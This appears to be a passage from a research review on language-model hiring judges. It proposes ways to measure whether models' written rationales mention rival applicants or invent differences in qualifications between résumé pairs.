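None of these four studies counted how often a rationale referred to another applicant. Many of the tests would have produced few such references. Fu and Shi's judges saw one questionnaire at a time, and the models in Roy and colleagues' fidelity check saw one résumé, as did those in Tan and colleagues' score-and-shortlist design. A model could still compare an applicant with "most candidates", but not with the actual rivals.

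In their comparative designs, Castleman and colleagues and Tan and colleagues did ask for reasons with both résumés in the prompt. Castleman and colleagues built 6,809 pairs, so if all nine models judged each pair once, the models would have written about 61,000 short justifications. A simple mention rate would not be very informative here, because when there are only two applicants, "the second candidate is stronger" already refers to the first, even though it gives no reason.

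Checking the differences that the justifications cite would be more useful. Castleman and colleagues know which qualifications they added to or removed from each résumé. For an unequal pair, they could check whether the justification names the qualification that makes one applicant better. For an equal pair, any claim that one applicant has a relevant qualification the other lacks should be false, unless the résumés contain construction errors. Counting these claims would give a rate of invented differences in qualifications. Claims about formatting would still need a human reader or a separate comparison of the layouts.

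Roy and colleagues' groups of four would be better for measuring the mention rate, because a model explaining its first choice could mention any of three rivals. Since the researchers also know the intended order of the résumés, they could see whether the model mentions the closest competitor or a weaker one. Asking for reasons with the résumés in all 24 orders would show whether a rival's position affects whether the model mentions it.
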